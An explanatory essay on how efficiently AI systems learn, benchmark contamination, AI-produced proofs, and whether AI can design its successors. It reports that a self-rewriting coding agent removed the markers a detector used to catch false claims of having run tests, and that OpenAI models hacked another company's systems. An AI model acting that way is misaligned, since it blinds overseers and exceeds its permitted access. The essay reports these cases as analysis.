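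When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word appears once in every thousand words of the original text, and a model writes a thousand words of training material for its successor. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't, the successor never learns it, and neither does any later model. Errors also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

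We would expect this from the data-processing inequality, since the chain never goes back to its source. Keeping the original text in the training data prevents much of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of it slowed the decline, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse if each generation's text was added to the original instead of replacing it. A checker also helps by discarding the worst mistakes before the next model learns from them. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage of good human text may be a fairly small obstacle if systems can train on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Collapse is therefore a danger when models learn only from their own output, and it does not show that such output is useless.

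### How much a child needs to hear

People learn language from far fewer words than machines do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Llama 3 learned several languages, a good deal of law and chemistry, and how to program, which no 13-year-old has done. Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting. But blind children learn to talk from about as many words as other children, so sight alone cannot explain the difference. Evolution must account for some of it, but the human genome can store at most about 750 megabytes, far less than the text Llama 3 was trained on. Children therefore probably inherit a better way of learning rather than a store of examples.

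Machines can do better than Llama 3 on this measure. Since 2023, researchers have held a contest, the BabyLM Challenge, to train the best model on no more than 100 million words. The best early entries matched or beat some models trained on thousands of times as much text on tests of grammar and simple comprehension, but they did not learn to converse as well as a 13-year-old.

Progress has been faster on learning from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test by the ARC Prize Foundation, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), gives the winning score in December 2026 as 91.25%. The winning systems are open-source and run without an internet connection. But entrants design their systems for this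 contest. The 2025 winner, for example, first trained on a large supply of artificial puzzles. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes account of earlier experience, that preparation makes the achievement less impressive.

### Learning that lasts

People keep learning all their lives, whereas companies usually stop changing a language model's weights before they release it. The model can use whatever appears in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights.

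One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The single-weight network learned to turn 2 into 6 by raising its weight to 3. Training it next to turn 2 into 10 would raise the weight to 5 and erase the earlier skill. A large network has room for both skills, but training on only the new one tends to disturb weights that the old one depends on. Mixing in old examples prevents this, but the amount of training grows as the examples accumulate.

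Chen and colleagues sort recent methods by how long the improvement lasts. When a model revises an answer, the improvement lasts only for that task. Some systems adjust their weights while they work, and these changes typically last for a single session. Others save notes, tools and tested procedures outside the network, and these can accumulate for as long as the system runs. This whole area was the largest in the survey, with 393 papers. One of the papers describes a weakness called "scientific amnesia", in which a system that does research may get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of how to do research.

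Saved notes are a limited substitute for learning, because a system has to find and reread the right note each time, whereas a practised driver brakes without looking anything up. But intelligence can persist without lasting learning. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet his IQ remained above average. He could not have built a career in a new subject, however, and a machine with the same limitation would struggle to outperform people at work that takes years unless its notes were very good. Nothing in principle prevents a network from changing its weights throughout its life, since the brain does something similar, but by late 2026 no method for doing this was as dependable as human learning over years.

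### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. Each of its 135 environments is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five action keys and an undo key, and in some games can click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and things can fall. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 hidden games are harder and mostly work in different ways.

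The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above human level. A machine that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. A machine that finishes three of a game's five levels, at twice the human number of actions, scores only 10% for that game. A very low score can therefore hide some real progress.

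The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% figure therefore does not mean that a typical person solves every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

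When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI had expected a higher score, so it examined the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. As a result, the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced overlong records with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

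In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on 55 hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other, the provider's adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
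|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so most of the gap must come from how well the model keeps track of what it has already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the headline comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

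The better score to use depends on the comparison. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with only its own notes. Astra's lower score with the standard harness suggests that it is worse at deciding what to write down than at working out the games.

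With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected that even successful machines would need much more exploration than people. But the score doesn't count the thinking between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

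Astra may also have had relevant practice. The foundation says developers weakened its earlier tests, deliberately or not, by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 was given one such puzzle as bare numbers, with no mention of the test, it used the test's colour code in its reasoning. A developer could also generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Practising on them would still help, though less, because the hidden games differ from the public ones.

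Even so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that trained systems fail whenever a task is new. Astra had to discover the rules and goals of games it had almost certainly never seen, and it did so in fewer moves than most people. The result is weaker evidence about tasks outside such games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way. In a real job, the goal may be unclear and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

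### Problems that nobody had solved

If a mathematical problem is really open, a model cannot simply take its solution from the training data. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists these problems, explained that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers, so the model's literature search was useful even though it produced no new solutions.

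Later results are harder to explain this way. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, assembled 68 open Erdős problems. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them. This is a small share, but most professional mathematicians would probably solve none in a comparable time. The results include the failures, so readers can see how many attempts produced the two solutions, which a list of successes alone wouldn't show.

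Companies have made much larger claims. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that in any network that can lose any one link without splitting apart, we can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use each edge twice. Genewein and colleagues list other claims from 2026, including a proof that a solution of the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in a finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers. They describe some results only as "candidate refutations" of a well-known conjecture in computer science.

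The evidence for these claims varies. Many come with a proof in Lean, which checks every step, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Even a Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true, so someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, so it is possible to prove there that "there is a number *x* such that 1/*x* = 0", which is false in ordinary mathematics. An experienced reader would notice this quickly, but a similar slip in a page of definitions could go unnoticed for some time.

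If even a few of these proofs are correct, models can go beyond the results in their training data. A proof works out what the axioms already imply, so this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so the objection that these proofs do too no longer separates machines from mathematicians. Inventing a new branch of mathematics, as Newton and Leibniz did, would be a harder test, and solving a stated problem doesn't show that a system could pass it.

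### Contaminated tests and hidden ones

Landgrebe and Smith object that many test scores are worthless as evidence because the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a problem called contamination. In one experiment they cite, researchers hid a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could supply it. Reasoning would not reveal which wrong answer the examiner had written, so the question was very probably in their training data. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

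Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for a model to repair. A repair counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped using it. The audit found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official repairs from memory. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs.

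Memorised repairs raise models' scores, while faulty tests lower them. At least 16% of the whole set had serious flaws, so even a very good model that had memorised nothing might have failed many of those problems. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private software, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the older one. Landgrebe and Smith accept that scores dropped partly because the new tasks were longer and harder.

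Companies can also choose which scores to publish. On a popular website where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 19 points too high on average.

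Hidden and newly made tests avoid some of these problems. If nobody outside the testing organisation has seen a question, a model cannot have memorised its answer. But when a model takes a hidden test over the internet, the company that owns the model receives the questions, so the foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks. The model may also have practised on similar material. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, but the model could have read a great deal about the original *Slay the Spire*.

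Human examinations have the same limitation. A student who passes a new calculus exam has usually worked through many old ones. We still conclude that the student can do calculus, but not that the student could have invented it. Likewise, a hidden test is evidence of ability on tasks roughly like those it contains, and that evidence weakens as the tasks become less similar.

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on hidden, constantly renewed tests that resist this kind of preparation. ARC-AGI-3 partly fits that description, since its games are new and most are hidden, and Astra's score counts against the prediction. They could fairly answer that the games are too simple and regular to resemble the open world. But if they can describe every success afterwards as interpolation, no result could count against their prediction. To make it testable, they would have to specify in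 advance how different a task must be from the machine's training data.

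## How far AI systems can design their successors

The people who build a new AI system have to decide what to improve, think of a way to do it, build the system and find out whether it is better. They do not start from a stated conjecture or a game with fixed rules. If machines could do all four steps, people would no longer be needed to make better ones.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he concluded that such a machine could design even better ones, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed each new machine could in turn design a better one.

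Good compared the machine with individuals, but no individual designs a modern AI system. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors, who also relied on chips, software and published research from elsewhere. A machine might therefore be better at design than any one of these people and still be unable to improve on itself, because that would mean improving on what they did together.

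Good could reply that a company can run thousands of copies of the machine. The fair comparison is then between many copies and an organisation, both with tools. No person could design a leading system alone, which also weakens the objection that no AI model could do so by itself.

Even if AI systems can design better successors, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may fail to occur if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if something else that research needs, such as computing power, runs short. Chalmers's argument from extendible methods requires only a better machine, so it doesn't depend on an explosion.

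### Three levels of successor design

AI systems could take part in designing their successors to very different degrees:

- They can help with parts of the work, for example by writing code or finding a faster way to do some arithmetic.
- They can run research under human direction. People might ask whether a new training method reduces forgetting, and the system would plan the experiments, carry them out and report the result.
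- They can design a successor without people, which includes deciding what to work on, judging the results and putting the new system into use.

People have used "recursive self-improvement" for all of these. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback that needs no people or that makes progress accelerate. On the broad definition used here, the process can occur at any of the three levels.

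An AI system can also build a model without human help and still produce something worse than itself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI system in a single prompt to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The experiment shows that an AI system can carry out the steps of building a model, but not that it can find an improvement its own makers missed.

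### Approving a successor by proof

A designer cannot fully predict a successor that is more intelligent than itself. A designer that could work out every move of a better chess program in advance would already play as well as that program. It therefore needs some reason other than a full prediction of the successor's behavior to believe that the successor will be an improvement.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most demanding standard in 2003. His *Gödel machine* is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and its goal. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for a proof that making a particular change now will achieve the goal better than continuing to search. If it finds one, the program makes the change.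 Schmidhuber proved that any such change is the best available, given the axioms, because the proof must account for other changes the machine might find by waiting.

This method works for some improvements. Suppose the machine sorts a million records with an algorithm that takes about a trillion steps, and it discovers one that takes about 20 million. It could prove that both algorithms always give the same result and that the new one is faster. But nobody knows how to write axioms that would let it prove that a new network will hold better conversations. Gödel's theorem also implies that some changes may be improvements even though the machine can never prove it.

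A more specific difficulty arises when the successor will also rely on proofs. Suppose that a robot may act only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. To build a cleverer robot that follows the same rule with the same system, the first robot needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is in fact safe, because it can't foresee everything the new robot will think of.

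The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why T cannot provide this guarantee. According to *Löb's theorem*, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Let P be "it is safe to switch off the reactor's cooling". If T proved that any proof it gives of P is correct, it would also prove that switching off the cooling is safe. The same holds for every other action, so a system that proved its own reliability in general would prove that every action is safe.

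The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Make a new system by adding "P is false" to T's axioms.
2. The new system can prove that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
3. Adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction only if T proves P. So the new system has in effect proved its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that. Adding "P is false" therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

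Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem for self-modifying machines in 2013, calling it the Löbian obstacle. A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. However, each generation then accepts fewer proofs than the one before, and a parent that starts ten levels above the weakest system can approve a line of only ten successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested ways around this, though each had drawbacks. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims instead of proving them all, and that comes to trust its own later judgements, but it is far too slow to use.

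This obstacle applies to any designer who insists on proof, including a human. It makes certainty about a successor hard to get, but a designer who accepts good evidence instead can still design a successor. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

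The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in 2025, is a self-rewriting program that uses tests in place of proofs. It consists of coding agents. A coding agent is software that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands, usually to repair other software. Since the agent is software too, it can also edit itself. Each round has four steps:

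1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent looks at a record of its own failures, proposes a change to its code and makes it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that doesn't help immediately may lead to one that does. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original. On a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at each repair and picking the best.

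Models had memorised some of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, but the original and the improved agents used the same language model, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Two further comparisons tested what did:

| Version of the system | Best score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Original agent, unchanged | 20% |
| Each change starts from the latest agent, with no archive | 23% |
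| The original agent makes all the changes | 39% |
| Full system | 50% |

The most interesting result is the difference between 39% and 50%, which suggests that agents that got better at repairing software also got better at improving agents, a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement. The evidence is limited, however, because each run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison many times.

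The agents redesigned only the tools around the language model. People still supplied the model, whose weights never changed, as well as the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents.

Testing also allowed a kind of cheating. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. A separate program detected false claims by looking for certain markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to.

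### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (2025), searches for better versions of any program that a computer can score. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and supplies an evaluator, a second program that scores each version. Gemini language models read some of the best versions so far, with their scores, and suggest changes. After the evaluator scores the new versions, AlphaEvolve stores the more promising and varied ones in a database for later rounds.

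| Task | Result | What the evaluator did |
|---|---|---|
| Assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity | Simulated past workloads |
| Speed up a routine used to train Gemini | Routine 23% faster, total training time 1% shorter | Timed the routine on real chips |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, where the best known general method took 49 | Checked that the answer was exactly right |

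AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so when it shortened Gemini's training it helped to produce its own successor, but it saved only 1% of the training time. If every generation saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 generations, and DeepMind noted that each round of improvement takes months.

People chose the problems and wrote the evaluators. Writing an evaluator is much easier for a routine than for a whole AI system. Timing a routine takes seconds, but testing whether a new way of learning produces a better model may mean training one for weeks, on chips that other projects need. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some past advances brought larger gains at larger scales, so small tests would have undervalued them.

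### What AI companies measured in 2026

The companies that build the leading models have much of the relevant evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling 15 months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but doing so requires no new ideas.

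In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level 4, at which Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At level 3 Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at this level or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5 the system would find the problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic found no area of work at that level.

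IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to assess that product. The figure may still be right, but outsiders can't yet check it. If Anthropic graded February and July in the same way, the rise between them is too large to be explained by the grading alone.

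We also can't infer much about speed from a share of tasks. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the research would go only 35% faster if nothing else changed. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, since people have to supervise it.

Other measures give very different impressions of the effect:

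| What people measured | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic's records |
| Productivity of Anthropic's researchers with Claude | About 4 times as high | Staff's own estimates |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | METR's survey of workers |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research | Less than 2 times as fast | Anthropic's judgement |

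Cunningham and colleagues collect the first three estimates. The last comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The estimates for Anthropic are smaller when they more directly measure progress, which is what matters. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may write more than anyone needs, and still has to wait for experiments to finish.

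People also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic report, questioned staff surveys for this reason. It also warned that research could speed up substantially before machines could do all of it.

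In 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern works under someone else's direction, so reaching the first goal would not mean that machines could design a successor without people. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions an early September 2026 update on this work, in which OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People therefore still decided whether the work went ahead.

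An outside test could show whether AI agents produce research that experts accept or merely carry out research. The companies' counts of tasks or lines of code cannot show this. Researchers could give agents the questions behind unpublished papers and let them plan and run the experiments. Experts could then compare the results with the original papers without knowing which were which.

### When improvements multiply

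Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company's AI ten points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better AI speeds up research, which tends to increase the lead. But the company has also used up a good idea, and the next one will be harder to find, which tends to reduce the lead.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the balance between these effects as a reproduction number, much like the number of people that each carrier of a disease infects:

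R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much one more point of AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after review, testing and integration into the next system, and σ is the productivity lost as ideas become harder to find. The lead grows if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one.

For example, let each point of ability be capable of raising research productivity by 12%, while the harder problems that remain lower it by 10%. If slow reviews and failed tests waste half the gain, R is 0.5 × 12/10 = 0.6. If the company manages to use the whole gain, R is 1.2. When research moves quickly compared with the time it takes to develop a new system, each development cycle multiplies the lead by about R:

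| Development cycles | Lead if R = 0.6 | Lead if R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 61.9 |

The AI starts out equally capable in both columns. In Burtsev's model, the threshold depends on how the research process works and need not match any particular level of intelligence. Adding computers or researchers can speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that R is above one, and R could pass one before anyone noticed progress accelerating.

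Companies also learn from each other. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 by itself, but an advance at either also contributes 0.4 to the other, their combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold that neither would reach alone.

A process that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Burtsev considers a case in which σ = 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* rises from 0 towards 1 as researchers approach the limit of their current methods. If the usable gain χ*a* stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when *x* reaches 0.6, and then keeps falling. A new method could move the limit and start the process again.

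In some models, ability even becomes infinite by a definite date. Ord shows that this requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. But if training a system always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 generations a year, however large each improvement is. Ability could still grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite ability, since some limit would intervene first. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) describes how limits on electrical power and data movement could by themselves rule out runaway growth.

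Whether a machine can design a better machine is a separate question from whether R exceeds one. If R were 0.6, each machine might still design a better one for centuries without an explosion. R could also exceed one while people chose every research problem, because in Burtsev's model the researchers and their AI form a single system.

### An estimate of where the process stands

Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition and try to estimate it. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computers. This happens if the product of three quantities is above one:

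- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year;
- how much research effort grows with each extra point of AI ability;
- how many points of ability better algorithms add, which they put at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Little is known about how much each point adds to research effort, but for the condition to hold, each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

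Cunningham and colleagues compare the 15% figure with a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude now makes them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The staff's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure is probably even further below 15%. If Claude only doubled their productivity, each point added about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining.

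But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If the first ten points had added nothing and the last six had produced the entire fourfold gain, each of those six would have added 26%, well above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which gives some reason to suspect a recent rise. So the calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about late 2026. In METR's note on the paper, two of its authors call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

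The results also depend on which feedback loops a model includes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop: better AI earns money that pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if machines do all software research and 5% of the research in other fields. Sceptics doubt the assumption that machines can do all software research.

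### Choosing problems, judging results and finding new paradigms

Sceptics can accept all the measured gains and still deny that AI systems are close to designing successors by themselves. People decided what was worth doing in the Darwin Gödel Machine, in AlphaEvolve and in the companies' research. Chen and colleagues likewise found that in nearly all the field's work, a system improves against a fixed standard while people check the outcome. They divide setting a direction into judging whether an idea worked and deciding which ideas deserve a check. Better checking could solve the first problem but doesn't help with the second.

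Proponents answer that directing research is less mysterious than it sounds. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that many of AI researchers' tasks would take a person a few hours. It reports that the length of task AI can do rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. A sceptic can reply that somebody first has to divide a research programme into such tasks. Some evidence on this comes from Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that judgement improves along with other abilities, though choosing the next step in a project may be easier than choosing the project.

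The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a tenth of the total time, the work can go at most ten times faster, even if machines do everything else instantly. Companies could let AI do the reviewing, but they would then depend on it to catch errors like the removal of the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A reviewer built from the same model might miss the same mistakes. Independent tests can reduce this risk, but somebody has to design them, which gets harder as the systems become more capable.

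New paradigms are the hardest advances for AI systems to produce. One example is the transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and which changed what other researchers could build. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will be good at improvements that are easy to measure but worse at breakthroughs, such as a way to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. Many measurable improvements also have a low limit. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

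Progress in AI may depend mainly on small improvements rather than breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three every year, largely through many small changes. AI systems that could find such changes would contribute a good deal to their successors. A sceptic may answer that the small changes were possible only because people had already found the paradigm. Since the fair comparison is with organisations, it is also reasonable to ask whether AI systems can produce the kind of idea that a whole field produces once in a decade. Nobody has shown that they can, but they have been doing research for too short a time for their failure so far to mean much.

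Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest a different gap. They argue that complete self-improvement requires introspection, meaning the ability to use an adequate description of oneself to simulate and change one's own workings. They find that current language models have this ability only in part. This limit may matter for a model that tries to improve itself from the inside, but it matters less in a laboratory, where an agent can open the files that contain a model's code and weights, run the model and measure what it does. Von Neumann's constructor likewise works from a tape and never has to examine itself.

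An experiment could test the dispute more directly. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before an important advance, such as the training method behind reasoning models, and run many copies of it with the computing power available at the time. They would tell the copies only to build a better system. If the copies made that advance or an equally good one, without anyone choosing the problems or judging the results, the sceptics' main objections would be much weaker. If the copies failed, the record of their attempts might show whether they had lacked a good question, a good test or a new idea.
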